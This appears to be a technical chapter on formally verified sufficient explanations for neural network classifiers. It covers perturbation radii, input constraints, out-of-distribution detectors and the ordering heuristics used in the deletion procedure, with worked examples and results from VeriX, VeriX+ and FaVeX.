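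In their tests on inputs of ten words, raising the radius ε from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the typical length of the smallest explanation from 5 words to 7.5. The run time of the faster of their two search methods rose from about 8 seconds to about 2,540 seconds, and the spread in run times at each radius was almost as large as the figure given here.

The choice of k also affects conclusions about bias. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only protected words, such as people's names, can flip it. A larger k gives a larger box, which makes such a flip easier to find. Their two examples used k = 27 and k = 375, and replacing a name with any of 375 words is a much less specific test of how names affect the network's decision.

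### Images: one digit and a taxiing aircraft

Wu and colleagues used VeriX to test the effect of the radius ε on one MNIST image of a "0". They lowered ε in steps from 100 per cent of the brightness range, where a free pixel can take any value, to 5 per cent, or about 13 of 255 grey levels. A colour map shows which pixels they could free at each step. Some were free even at 100 per cent, more became free at each smaller radius, and the pixels that had to stay fixed even at 5 per cent roughly traced the shape of the "0". At 1 per cent, every pixel was free because the network was robust to all such changes. Wu and colleagues conclude that a suitable ε is hard to choose in advance, because a large one frees very few pixels and a small one frees nearly all of them. They suggest showing users the map and letting them pick a radius for their application.

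A pixel's colour depends partly on which other pixels are free, so it does not measure that pixel's sensitivity alone. In the three-feature network at ε = 0.7, {1} is a subset-minimal explanation even though changing feature 1 alone never alters the answer. Feature 1 has to stay fixed only because features 2 and 3 are already free.

Wu and colleagues used a small fixed radius, ε = 5 per cent, to explain the distance estimates of the taxiing system introduced earlier. As expected, the explanations contained the more distant line on the taxiway and the centre line. They also contained part of the empty area at the bottom of the image, presumably because the network has to detect whether a line is there.

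Wu and colleagues' proof allows only the free pixels to change. It therefore does not support their inference that modest disturbances, such as a change in brightness due to the weather, will not compromise taxiing, because different weather would alter the kept pixels too. Covering a 5 per cent change to the whole image would require proving that the empty set is sufficient at that radius. The guarantee also concerns the network's original estimate, not the aircraft's true position. In the six published examples, the two differed by between 2 and 20 centimetres before any pixel changed.

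### What adversarial training does to explanations

Since explanations depend on robustness, training a network to be more robust should change them. In the VeriX+ paper, Wu and colleagues compared two networks for MNIST digits at ε = 5 per cent. They trained one normally and the other adversarially, with training images that included some altered to mislead the network. They explained 300 correct and 300 incorrect predictions in each setting, using both original and maliciously altered images.

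| Training | Images | ε-robust, among correct predictions | Average size, correct (pixels) | Average size, incorrect (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | original | 4% | 177 | 399 |
| normal | altered | 0% | 466 | 562 |
| adversarial | original | 52.3% | 128 | 311 |
| adversarial | altered | 6.7% | 299 | 536 |

Adversarial training raised the share of correctly classified original images that were ε-robust from 4 to 52.3 per cent, and shrank the average explanation from 177 to 128 pixels. Accuracy fell from 93.76 to 92.85 per cent on original images and rose from 23.66 to 82.66 per cent on altered images.

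The two averages cover different sets of images because each leaves out the images that are ε-robust for its network. Of the 300 correct originals, 288 remain for the normally trained network, but only about 143 remain for the adversarially trained one. Counting each ε-robust image as an explanation of size zero would give averages of about 170 and 61 pixels. The published averages therefore understate how much smaller the adversarially trained network's explanations are at this radius.

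Wu and colleagues interpret the smaller explanations as a sign that the network has learned which pixels carry the key information. A simpler possibility is that a more robust network tolerates larger changes everywhere, so a radius of 5 per cent is a weaker test for it, and weaker tests give smaller explanations. The three-feature network can show the same effect without any change in how it weighs its features. At ε = 0.7, it needs to keep one feature. Lowering the constant 0.4 in the formula for m to 0.1 makes the lowest score with all features free 0.1, so the empty set is sufficient. Comparing the two MNIST networks at several radii, including one at which few images are ε-robust for either, would help distinguish the two interpretations.

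### Choosing a radius and reporting it

Huang and Marques-Silva say only that ε depends on how many inputs the explanation should cover, or on how much robustness the user wants. For sensor data, a reasonable choice is the size of ordinary noise. A camera's pixels fluctuate slightly from frame to frame, and few people need an explanation that still holds when half the image is replaced at random. A small ε also makes verification faster and explanations shorter.

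For decisions about people, a small radius can be misleading. Suppose a loan model scales ages from 18 to 98 to the range from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.05, an explanation that leaves out age guarantees only that a difference of up to four years would not change the decision. The applicant may reasonably take it to mean that age played no role, but only the unrestricted version can establish that. The same problem occurs in the three-feature network at ε = 0.7, where {1} is a valid explanation of the "yes", yet the input (1, 0, 0) has the same value for feature 1 and gets a "no".

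The problem is worse for features that can only be 0 or 1, because a Chebyshev radius below 1 does not allow them to change at all. Such a feature will never appear in a subset-minimal explanation, however strongly the network relies on it, so an auditor looking for a protected characteristic encoded this way would miss it. Giving these features their full domain and restricting only the continuous ones solves the problem. The definition used by La Malfa and colleagues already permits different restrictions, since it assigns each feature its own set of allowed changes.

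The unrestricted version avoids these problems and needs no parameter, but its explanations are larger and its queries are harder to solve. A counterexample may also be an input that could never occur, though this can happen even within a small radius.

Where no single radius is clearly right, results at several radii are more informative. They should be reported with the norm, the feature scaling and the number of inputs that were ε-robust at each radius. Separate runs at each radius can give confusing results, even if they test the features for removal in the same order. With the order 3, 2, 1, the three-feature network gives {1, 2} at ε = 1, {2} at 0.82 and {1} at 0.7, so feature 1 disappears and then returns. Starting at the largest radius and shrinking the previous explanation at each step avoids this. The previous explanation is still sufficient at the smaller radius, so the procedure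 only has to remove features that have become unnecessary. Here it gives {1, 2}, then {2}, then {2} again.

One can also choose a set of features to hold fixed and report how far the others can move before the guarantee fails. In the three-feature network, {1} guarantees the answer for every radius below 0.80, {2} for every radius below about 0.867, and {3} over the whole domain. A set that is sufficient at one radius is also sufficient at every smaller one, so a verifier can narrow down each limit by binary search.

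## Ruling out inputs that cannot occur

An explanation may have to keep a feature only because the verifier found a counterexample that could never occur. Suppose a classifier has two yes-or-no features, "is pregnant" and "is a woman", and answers "yes" when they have the same value. A pregnant woman gets a "yes", but "is pregnant" is not sufficient on its own, because a pregnant man would get a "no". Once a rule excludes pregnant men, "is pregnant" is sufficient. Gorji and Rubin use a function of this form in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*.

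The same thing happens with images. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) describes a classifier that separates pictures of "0" from pictures of "1". Filling the free pixels with part of a cat may flip its answer, so a set of pixels can fail the test even if it guarantees the answer for every real picture of either digit. Such completions are out of distribution, meaning unlike the data the network learned from. A small radius excludes many of them, but it also excludes realistic inputs far from the actual one. The alternative is to state which inputs can occur.

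### Adding a rule to the query

An input constraint φ is a rule that every real input obeys. With φ, a set S is sufficient if:

for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, and x obeys φ, then κ(x) = c.

The counterexample search gains a fifth condition, that x obeys φ. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) applies this definition to any classifier that a solver can encode. Many rules are easy to write down. For example, "x3 is at least x1" is already a linear constraint. For features that are 0 or 1, "every husband is married" becomes married ≥ husband, and "every married man is a husband" becomes husband ≥ married + male − 1. If a verifier accepts only a range for each input, the network can compute x1 − x3 as an extra output, and the query can require that output to be at most 0.

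A rule only removes completions, so a set that was sufficient before stays sufficient. An insufficient set becomes sufficient if the rule excludes all its counterexamples. Every subset-minimal explanation found without the rule therefore contains one that is subset-minimal with it, but the guarantee is narrower because it covers only inputs that obey φ.

The query would also be UNSAT if no completion obeyed the rule, regardless of what the network computes. This cannot happen if the actual input v obeys the rule, because v is a completion of every set. But suppose the rule is x3 ≥ x1 and the actual input is (1, 0, 0), which breaks it. Fixing features 1 and 3 at their actual values leaves no permitted completion, so a verifier would certify {1, 3} as sufficient for both "yes" and "no". A tool should therefore first check the actual input against every rule, and any rule that a genuine input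 breaks is false.

A tool must also ignore impossible inputs rather than count them as belonging to the other class. Gorji and Rubin show the difference on a decision tree that predicts whether a patient with a head injury will have a favourable outcome, using data on 6,945 patients. Each age band is a separate 0-or-1 input. Without constraints, one patient's prediction had a single explanation with four conditions, two of which were "not in age band 6" and "not in age band 7". Adding the rule that each patient belongs to exactly one band allowed "in age band 1" to replace both, leaving three conditions. When impossible patients counted as unfavourable outcomes, the only explanation listed the value of every age, eye, motor, verbal and pupil input.

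### The three-feature network with one rule

Suppose every input that can occur in the three-feature network obeys x3 ≥ x1, as the actual input (1, 1, 1) does. If x1 stays at 1, x3 must also be 1, because no feature can exceed 1. Only x2 can still vary, and the score is m = 1.35 + 1.25·x2, which is always positive. So {1} is now sufficient, and its old counterexample, (1, 0, 0), is ruled out because it violates x3 ≥ x1.

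| Kept features | Lowest m without the rule | Lowest m with x3 ≥ x1 | Sufficient with the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.65 | −0.48 | no |
| {1} | −0.65 | 1.35 | yes |
| {2} | −0.4 | −0.4 | no |
| {3} | 0.6 | 0.6 | yes |
| {1, 2} | 0.6 | 2.6 | yes |

The other three sets contain feature 3 and were already sufficient. The subset-minimal explanations change from {3} and {1, 2} to {3} and {1}, because feature 2 is now superfluous in {1, 2}.

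The rule also changes the contrastive sets. Without it, the minimal ones were {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Now changing features 2 and 3 no longer flips the answer, because the rule forces x3 to stay at 1 when x1 = 1, so only {1, 3} remains. Yu and colleagues prove that the hitting-set duality still holds for any rule that the actual input obeys, so the minimal sufficient sets here are {1} and {3}, the minimal sets that hit {1, 3}. Yu and colleagues also prove that every minimal contrastive set found with a rule contains one found without it. Rules therefore tend to make sufficient sets smaller and contrastive sets larger.

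### A reason or a fact about the data

It is questionable whether {1} is a reason for the network's "yes", because fixing x1 at 1 guarantees the answer only by also fixing x3 at 1, which was already sufficient. If we delete x1 from both hidden nodes, the first becomes ReLU(x2 + 2·x3 − 1) and the second is always 0, so the network ignores feature 1. With the rule in force, {1} is still a subset-minimal explanation of the "yes" at (1, 1, 1), with a lowest score of 0.6.

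Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call explanations of this kind superfluous and show that there can be very many of them. In one of their examples, the classifier returns the last of n binary features, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others are 1. With 11 features, all equal to 1, the decision has 252 subset-minimal explanations that each consist of five features the classifier never reads, and one that consists of the feature it does read.

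A rule about which inputs can occur can even make a feature value that counts against a decision sufficient to explain it. Yu and colleagues consider a classifier that answers 1 if at least two of the features a, b and c are 1. At (1, 1, 0), the only subset-minimal explanation is {a, b}. If real inputs with c = 0 always have a = 1 and b = 1, then {c} becomes sufficient too, although c = 0 is the only one of the three values that counts against the answer.

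As a remedy, Cooper and Amgoud propose comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same inputs and more. In the three-feature network, every permitted input with x1 = 1 also has x3 = 1, but not the other way round, so {3} covers more and {1} is discarded. Checking whether a set is sufficient is co-NP-complete, while checking that no other explanation has strictly greater coverage is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe to be harder. Gorji and Rubin chose not to require maximal coverage because doing so can eliminate shorter explanations. That requirement would remove "in age band 1" from the head-injury example, since "not in band 6 or 7" applies to more patients.

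Coverage also fails when two features determine each other. If the rule were x3 = x1, then {1} and {3} would cover exactly the same inputs, and the method could return either, even for the network that ignores feature 1. A more direct test is to repeat the query without the rule. {3} passes and {1} does not, so {1} depends on the rule. Yu and colleagues extend this to many rules. Their procedure first tests the explanation with no rules. If that test fails, it restores them and tries to remove each one in turn, keeping a rule only if the proof fails without it. The user then sees the explanation along with the rules it relies on. This requires up to one query per rule, which took little time for their models but could take long for a network on which each query takes minutes.

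There is a similar dispute about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging what each one adds as the features become known in different orders. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare a version that breaks the correlations between features with one that preserves them. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features, leaving out body mass index. The version that breaks correlations gave body mass index no credit, but the version that preserves them gave it some, because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs.

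Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the application. For a loan model, they ranked each applicant's features with each version and set the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much more with the ranking that ignored correlations, because its top features were ones the model uses. For gene data with 40 known causal genes among 1,000, the ranking that preserved correlations recovered more of the causal genes. By the same reasoning, someone auditing a loan network should prefer {3} to {1}, but a researcher who uses the network to learn about applicants may find {1} just as informative.

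This matters most for protected characteristics. If the data labels all married men, and only married men, as husbands, an explanation of a network that relies on sex can list "husband" and omit sex. The explanation is valid, but an auditor who looks only for the word "sex" would miss the dependence. An auditor can also add this equivalence as a rule on purpose, to find out which permitted features can stand in for a forbidden one.

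### Rules mined from data

Some rules hold by definition. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) notes that the conditions in a tree are usually not independent when the original attributes are numerical or categorical. For example, an applicant over 60 is also over 25. The PyXAI software library encodes such rules when it computes an explanation, according to its documentation page *Theories*. Other rules are regularities that someone has to discover, and these can be wrong.

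Yu and colleagues extract rules automatically from the training data. They remove the class column, treat each remaining feature in turn as the prediction target, and use a solver to list short if-then rules that no row violates. One such rule from census data is "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married". They ran the method on 62 versions of 24 public datasets, with numerical features grouped into four to six intervals. With at most five conditions per rule, it found an average of 1,964 rules per dataset, and extraction took less than 30 seconds for 59 of the 62.

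They then computed explanations for three kinds of model, with and without the rules. One kind was the binarized neural network, whose weights and activations take only two values. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanation and of the smallest contrastive set for these networks.

| Dataset (features) | Explanation, no rules | Explanation, with rules | Contrastive set, no rules | Contrastive set, with rules |
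|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (65) | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| compas (16) | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| lending (35) | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| recidivism (29) | 7.01 | 4.01 | 1.42 | 1.82 |

The rules cut explanation sizes by 37 to 60 per cent, and reduced the average time per explanation for these networks from 196 to 152 milliseconds. In some cases, the smallest explanation fell from 17 features to 2. Such large drops are welcome but also suspect, because some of the short explanations may be of the same kind as {1}. The published averages do not distinguish explanations that drop a feature needed only to exclude impossible inputs from explanations that replace the network's reasons with correlated features.

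*Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2025) reports reductions of more than 96 per cent in some cases for decision trees and random forests. Its method also accepts only rules with no exceptions in the data, and users can remove any they do not trust. One of the paper's example rules, that every loan applicant over 60 has a permanent job, shows why this option is useful. The rule may hold for a particular table of past applicants, but a future applicant over 60 could be retired.

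A proof that assumes a false rule is still correct, but the explanation guarantees nothing for inputs that break the rule. In the three-feature network, the input (1, 0, 0) would match the explanation {1} and still get a "no". Leaving out a true rule can only make the explanation longer than necessary, but including a false one can make the guarantee fail on real people.

The rules that Yu and colleagues extracted were on average more than 99 per cent accurate on held-out data. But with 1,964 rules that are each 99.08 per cent accurate, a new row would break about 18 on average, although the violations may be concentrated in a few unusual rows. For a single explanation, the relevant measure is how often new inputs break any of the rules it relies on, which is easy to calculate using the procedure for listing those rules.

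An auditor can also test how wrong a numerical rule can be before the explanation fails. To do this, the auditor replaces x3 ≥ x1 with x3 ≥ x1 − t, where t is the tolerated error. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the score is 2·x3 − 0.65, which is positive when x3 is above 0.325. So {1} stays sufficient for every t below 0.675. An explanation that tolerates this much error depends on the rule far less than one that fails at t = 0.01.

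The most extreme way to learn constraints from data is to treat the dataset's rows as the only possible inputs. Cooper and Amgoud show that finding a subset-minimal explanation then takes time proportional to the number of rows times the square of the number of features, even for a black-box model. But the resulting explanations can contradict each other. Suppose the data include mice and eagles but no platypus. "Feeds its young milk" then explains why a mouse is a mammal, and "lays eggs" explains why an eagle is not. A platypus does both, so the two explanations imply opposite answers for it. Explanations proved over all possible inputs cannot conflict in this way.

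### Detectors and density models

Nobody can write down a rule that separates pictures of digits from noise, but a second model can learn to tell them apart. Amir and colleagues add such a model, an out-of-distribution detector, to the definition, so that a set is sufficient if every completion the detector accepts gets the same class. They prove that, under mild conditions, explaining a model together with a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector. Simple models therefore lose much of their advantage. The smallest sufficient explanation of a linear classifier takes polynomial time to find, but with a neural network as the detector, finding it becomes as hard as it is for a neural network classifier. When the classifier is already a neural network, the complexity class stays the same because one larger network can combine both, though the verifier has more ReLUs to handle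 in practice.

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses a density model, which estimates how typical an input is. The model is a flow, a neural network that can run in both directions and turns simple random numbers into realistic data. Its layers keep it piecewise linear, so an SMT solver can encode it exactly. The design of the layers and the distribution of the random numbers also make the most typical inputs, up to any chosen share of the probability, correspond to a region described by linear constraints. The verifier searches that region, and the flow turns each point in it into an image.

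They checked whether a classifier of 10 × 10 pixel digit images was always confident when it answered "7" or "8". Without the flow, the counterexamples were noise. When they used the flow to restrict the search to the most typical 1 per cent of inputs, the counterexamples looked like a 7 and an 8. Using this method for sufficient explanations instead would require some changes. Each flow modelled a single digit, but an explanation needs a model of all the classes, because a model of one class would contain few counterexamples. The pixels kept in the explanation would also become conditions on the flow's output, whereas without a flow they are constants that the verifier can remove at the start.

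The threshold also greatly affects how many real inputs the guarantee covers. If the density model is accurate, a region covering only the most typical 1 per cent leaves out 99 of every 100 real inputs, quite possibly including the one to explain. Covering 99 per cent requires a much larger region, and Abu Zaid and colleagues found that Marabou's run time rose steeply as the region grew. Marabou reached the 200-second limit on a property that the incomplete verifier ERAN proved in 20 milliseconds.

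A learned detector makes the same two kinds of mistake as a mined rule. If it accepts noise, the explanation may keep unnecessary features. If it rejects real inputs, the guarantee does not cover them. The rejected inputs are likely to be unusual ones, such as an applicant with a rare combination of circumstances who falls below a density threshold.

### Why an auditor may want the impossible inputs

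Deployed systems receive inputs that should not exist because a clerk ticks the wrong box, a sensor fails, or an applicant lies on a form, and the network still returns a decision. Attackers also look for unusual inputs. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) acknowledge that out-of-distribution completions can distort a test of sufficiency, and they train networks on partly replaced inputs to reduce the problem. They also note that in safety-critical systems, it may be crucial to know whether any completion changes the answer. Abu Zaid and colleagues used their flow to search atypical inputs and found strange-looking digits that the classifier labelled with high confidence.

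A counterexample that cannot occur may also reveal something about the network. If a pregnant man would get a different decision from a pregnant woman, the network responds to sex, even if no such man ever applies. A constraint that rules out pregnant men removes this evidence. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* gives a harmless example of the same effect, using a decision tree that classifies whether X has won a game of noughts and crosses. Once the constraints include the rule that players take turns, one explanation of "X has won" includes no X. It lists three blank squares and one O, which imply the result under the rules of the game, so it reveals very little about how the tree classifies boards.

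The choice depends on what enforces the rule. If software upstream of the network guarantees it, as with a drop-down menu that allows only one housing status, the constraint belongs in every query, because no input that breaks it can reach the network. An operator can enforce other rules by rejecting any input that breaks them or referring it to a person. Likewise, if the deployed system refuses every input that a detector rejects, an explanation computed with that detector covers every decision the system makes, even if the detector matches the real distribution poorly.

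If nothing enforces the rules about which inputs can occur, an audit of what the network responds to should leave out rules that only usually hold. An analysis of manipulation should leave them out too, since an attacker has no reason to follow them. An explanation for an applicant can reasonably use rules that an expert has checked. Without them, it may list features only to exclude inputs such as pregnant men, which doesn't help the applicant. The explanation should state the rules it relies on, and the auditor should have the version computed without them.

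## Finding a subset-minimal explanation

Once the radius and any input constraints are fixed, a verifier can decide whether a given set of features is sufficient. Testing every subset is impractical, since 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Finding a subset-minimal explanation takes only one test per feature if each test builds on the results of the earlier ones.

### The deletion procedure

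The standard method starts with the full set of features, which is always sufficient, and tries to remove them one at a time:

1. Keep every feature at its actual value, and list the features in some traversal order.
2. Take the next feature on the list. Free it, along with all the features freed so far, and ask the verifier for a counterexample.
3. If the query is UNSAT, leave the feature free. If it is SAT, return the feature to its actual value and keep it for good.
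4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the list. The features still kept are the explanation.

The procedure predates its use on neural networks. *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) credits it to a 1990 paper by Selman and Levesque. Wu and colleagues based their version in VeriX on a 1991 method for finding minimal sets of conflicting constraints in linear programs. The two problems have the same structure because the kept values, the network's equations and the requirement that the class be different are also conflicting constraints. The procedure removes kept values as long as the remaining constraints still conflict. Ignatiev and colleagues applied it to neural networks, and *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes it in essentially the same form.

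### Why one pass is enough

The final set is sufficient because the kept set is sufficient at the start and shrinks only when an UNSAT answer proves that the smaller set is sufficient too.

The final set is also subset-minimal. If the procedure kept feature j, the verifier returned a counterexample x when j was tested. This x differs from the actual input v only in j and in features that were already free. Later steps never fix a free feature again, so x still differs from v only in j and in features that are free at the end. Therefore x is a completion of the final set without j, and it has a different class from v, so removing j would break the guarantee. The same argument applies to every other kept feature.

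In symbols, let Fⱼ be the free features just before the test of j, and F the free features at the end:

Fⱼ ⊆ F, and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Fⱼ ∪ {j}, so xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside F ∪ {j}.

The proof works for any radius and any input constraints, as long as they stay the same throughout. If the radius shrank partway through, an earlier counterexample might fall outside it, and the feature kept because of that counterexample might no longer be needed. Minimality also requires a complete verifier. If a query times out, the procedure can keep the feature, and the explanation is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

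Two features may be irrelevant individually but critical together, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME*. A program therefore can't test each feature separately against the full input and then free all those that pass. In the three-feature network, freeing any one feature leaves the "yes" intact, but freeing all three does not. However, if changing one feature alone can flip the answer, that feature belongs to every sufficient explanation, so a program can run these tests in parallel and keep all the features that fail.

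The counterexample for a kept feature always changes that feature, because the verifier has already proved that changing only the other free features cannot change the class. Keeping the feature fixed therefore helps to rule out the counterexample's class. For an image of a handwritten "1", Wu and colleagues show which kept pixels have counterexamples that the network classifies as an "8", a "5" or a "2". But the verifier may return any counterexample, so a pixel whose counterexample is classified as an "8" may also be needed to rule out a "5".

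### What it costs

The procedure tests each feature exactly once, so the number of tests grows linearly with the number of features. But each test is an NP-complete problem, and later tests tend to be harder because more features are free by then.

Wu and colleagues timed checks and explanations at a radius of 3 per cent. For a fully connected MNIST digit network, in which every node feeds every node in the next layer, a check took 0.013 seconds on average and an explanation took 161 seconds. For a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, checks averaged 0.48 seconds and explanations averaged 83 minutes. For a convolutional network trained on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, an explanation took more than three and a half hours.

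### Two orders, two answers

The proof holds for every traversal order, but different orders can produce different explanations. Here is the procedure on the three-feature network at (1, 1, 1), with free features ranging over their whole domains:

| Order | Feature tested | Kept during the test | Verifier's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | {2, 3} | UNSAT (lowest m is 1.6) | free |
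| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | {3} | UNSAT (lowest m is 0.6) | free |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | none | SAT, e.g. (1, 0, 0) | keep |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | {1, 2} | UNSAT (lowest m is 0.6) | free |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | {2} | SAT, e.g. (0, 1, 0) | keep |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | {1} | SAT, e.g. (1, 0, 0) | keep |

Of the six possible feature orders, the two that begin with feature 3 give {1, 2}, and the other four give {3}.

Early tests are easier to pass because most of the other features are still fixed. By the end, many features are free and the worst completion is much worse, so the procedure tends to keep features it tests late. It returns any subset-minimal explanation whose features are tested last. It frees every feature before them, since the explanation is sufficient without those features, and then cannot free any feature in the explanation. Some order therefore leads to a smallest explanation, but choosing that order with certainty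 would require already knowing the explanation.

The order can also hide a feature. If feature 3 were a protected characteristic, an organisation could test it first and truthfully report {1, 2}, even though fixing feature 3 alone guarantees the same answer. A feature tested first stays in the explanation only if changing it alone can flip the decision. An auditor looking for a protected characteristic should therefore test it last. Even then, a single run can miss it. If feature 1 were the protected characteristic, the order 2, 3, 1 would test it last but give {3}, although feature 1 belongs to the other subset-minimal explanation. Anyone who publishes an explanation should say how they chose the order.

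### The first results on neural networks

In experiments presented in 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues ran the procedure on the twelve small tabular datasets mentioned earlier, which have between 9 and 32 features. The average explanation contained between 28.5 and 86.7 per cent of the features, depending on the dataset, with a mean of 60.5 per cent. Sizes also varied greatly within a dataset. On the australian dataset, which has 14 features, explanations averaged 8.8 features and ranged from 1 to 14.

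For the two-digit MNIST networks, the average explanation contained 64 per cent of the pixels, or about 500 of 784. Later papers report much smaller explanations, but these are not directly comparable because those papers usually let the free pixels vary only within a small radius of their original values.

Ignatiev and colleagues also trained four networks on the congressional voting data and explained their predictions for one record classified as Republican. The explanations contained three to five votes, compared with at least nine for Shih and colleagues' Bayesian network classifier. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that neural networks may generalise better, but one record is very weak evidence for that. The four networks gave different explanations for the same record, because each explanation describes a particular trained network rather than the data.

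Their images show how much the order affects what a person sees. The procedure tested pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, and for a "1" and a "3" it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. The result is correct, but it gives no reasonable hint why the image is a "1". Testing the pixels farthest from the centre first, or dark pixels before light ones, produced different explanations. None of the explanations for the "1" followed the shape of the digit exactly. The strokes of a "1" often lie inside the area of a "3", so some background pixels have to stay dark to rule out a "3".

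### Ranking the features before the search

The procedure tends to keep the features it tests last, so most tools estimate how much each feature matters and test the least important ones first. A bad estimate makes the explanation larger, but the explanation is still sufficient and subset-minimal.

VeriX orders features from lowest to highest sensitivity, which is the drop in the network's confidence when one feature changes to a chosen value and the others stay the same. Wu and colleagues set the pixel to 0 for traffic signs, but reversed its brightness for digits, where background pixels are often already 0. In the three-feature network, setting features 1, 2 and 3 to 0 one at a time lowers m by 1, 1.25 and 2 respectively. This gives the order 1, 2, 3, which leads to the smallest explanation, {3}.

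On 100 MNIST images, the sensitivity order gave explanations of 180.6 pixels on average, compared with 294.2 for a random order. On 100 traffic signs, the difference was much smaller (357.0 against 383.5 pixels). Wu and colleagues also tried 100 random orders on each of ten digits, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation, so a good ranking works better than repeating the search with random orders, at least on digits.

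The sensitivity score has an obvious mismatch with distance-restricted explanations. It measures the effect of turning a pixel black, for example, when the explanation may allow the pixel to change by only 1 per cent. VeriX+ instead lets one feature vary within the radius, fixes all the others, and computes a lower bound on the logit of the predicted class. It uses bound propagation, which passes ranges or linear bounds through the network layer by layer and is much cheaper than an exact query. Features with the highest lower bounds come first, because changing them does the least damage. Wu and colleagues compared this order with the sensitivity order on the first 100 test inputs for each image classifier, leaving out ε-robust images. The radius was 5 per cent for MNIST and 1 per cent for the other two datasets:

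| Network | Sensitivity order (pixels) | Bound-propagation order (pixels) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 | 179.5 | 4% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 | 100.8 | 5% |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529.4 | 333.6 | 37% |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569.0 | 355.8 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 | 465.8 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 | 553.5 | 17% |

The bound-propagation order also helped on two transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The average explanation fell from 150.2 to 91.2 pixels for aircraft taxiing, and from 20 to 15 tokens (words or parts of words) for film reviews. Changing the order during the search adds little to this gain. QuickXplain, an algorithm that tests features in groups and rearranges them as it runs, cut the average for the convolutional GTSRB network from 569.0 to 506.0 pixels when it started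 from the sensitivity order, but by only half a pixel when it started from the bound-propagation order.

In an earlier version of the paper, Wu and colleagues speculated that the improvement on MNIST was small because the old explanations were already close to the smallest possible. Later measurements suggest this is not true of MNIST networks in general. De Palma and colleagues ran both orders on four other MNIST networks, at radii from 0.1 to 0.25, and the bound-propagation order gave explanations 12 to 22 per cent smaller.

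### Ranking by the margin over the closest rival

De Palma and colleagues argue that the VeriX+ score measures the wrong quantity, because a prediction changes only when a rival's logit overtakes that of the predicted class. Suppose the predicted class has a logit of 10 and its only rival has 5. Changing pixel A can lower both logits by 2, while changing pixel B can lower the predicted class's logit by 1 and raise the rival's by 3. VeriX+ tests B first because B lowers the predicted class's logit less, even though changing B can cut the margin from 5 to 1 and changing A leaves it at 5.

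Their tool, FaVeX, therefore ranks features by a lower bound on the margin between the predicted class and its closest rival. The bound can come from simple interval arithmetic or from α-CROWN, which is slower but usually tighter. In the three-feature network, m is already a margin, so both tools would use the same scores. The lowest value of m is 1.6 when only feature 1 varies, 1.35 when only feature 2 varies and 0.6 when only feature 3 varies, which again gives the order 1, 2, 3.

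The table shows the average explanation size in pixels for each order. The fully connected networks have two hidden layers of the stated width.

| Network and dataset | VeriX order | VeriX+ order | FaVeX order, α-CROWN | FaVeX order, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 10, MNIST | 91.3 | 72.1 | 79.9 | 70.9 |
| Width 10, GTSRB | 737.0 | 357.3 | 352.3 | 355.5 |
| Width 50, MNIST | 94.0 | 77.5 | 102.4 | 82.7 |
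| Width 50, GTSRB | 851.6 | 289.6 | 287.0 | 287.3 |
| Width 50, CIFAR-10 | 310.6 | 222.7 | 204.2 | 221.0 |
| 3-layer convolutional, MNIST | 282.8 | 247.4 | 289.9 | 254.7 |
| 3-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 765.5 | 468.9 | 462.1 | 466.4 |
| 7-layer convolutional, MNIST | 547.0 | 429.3 | 552.3 | 456.7 |
| 7-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 945.0 | 735.7 | 733.3 | 729.3 |

The figures for the convolutional networks are weaker evidence. They are averages over only ten images for the 3-layer networks and three for the 7-layer ones. The explanations also may not be subset-minimal, because they include pixels that the verifier could not decide within its time limit.

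On GTSRB and CIFAR-10, a FaVeX order always gives the smallest explanations, but they are usually about 1 per cent smaller than those from the VeriX+ order and never more than about 8 per cent smaller. On MNIST, the VeriX+ order gives smaller explanations than the better FaVeX order on three of the four networks, by 3 to 6 per cent. On the smallest MNIST network, FaVeX gives 70.9 pixels and VeriX+ gives 72.1. The margin is the more logical quantity to rank by, but the choice between these two scores matters much less than replacing the sensitivity order.

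Tighter bounds don't reliably produce a better order either. On all four MNIST networks, α-CROWN led to larger explanations than intervals did, and on three of them it did worse than even the sensitivity order. This may be because a tight bound for one pixel relies on effects inside the network that cancel out while everything else is fixed. Once hundreds of other pixels can vary, these effects may no longer cancel out.

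### What single-feature scores miss

All these scores change one feature at a time, so they can miss how features work together. Consider a different network with three features between 0 and 1, which answers "yes" when m is positive:

m = 1 + 4·x1 + 4·x2 − ReLU(11 − 5·x1 − 5·x2 − 11·x3)

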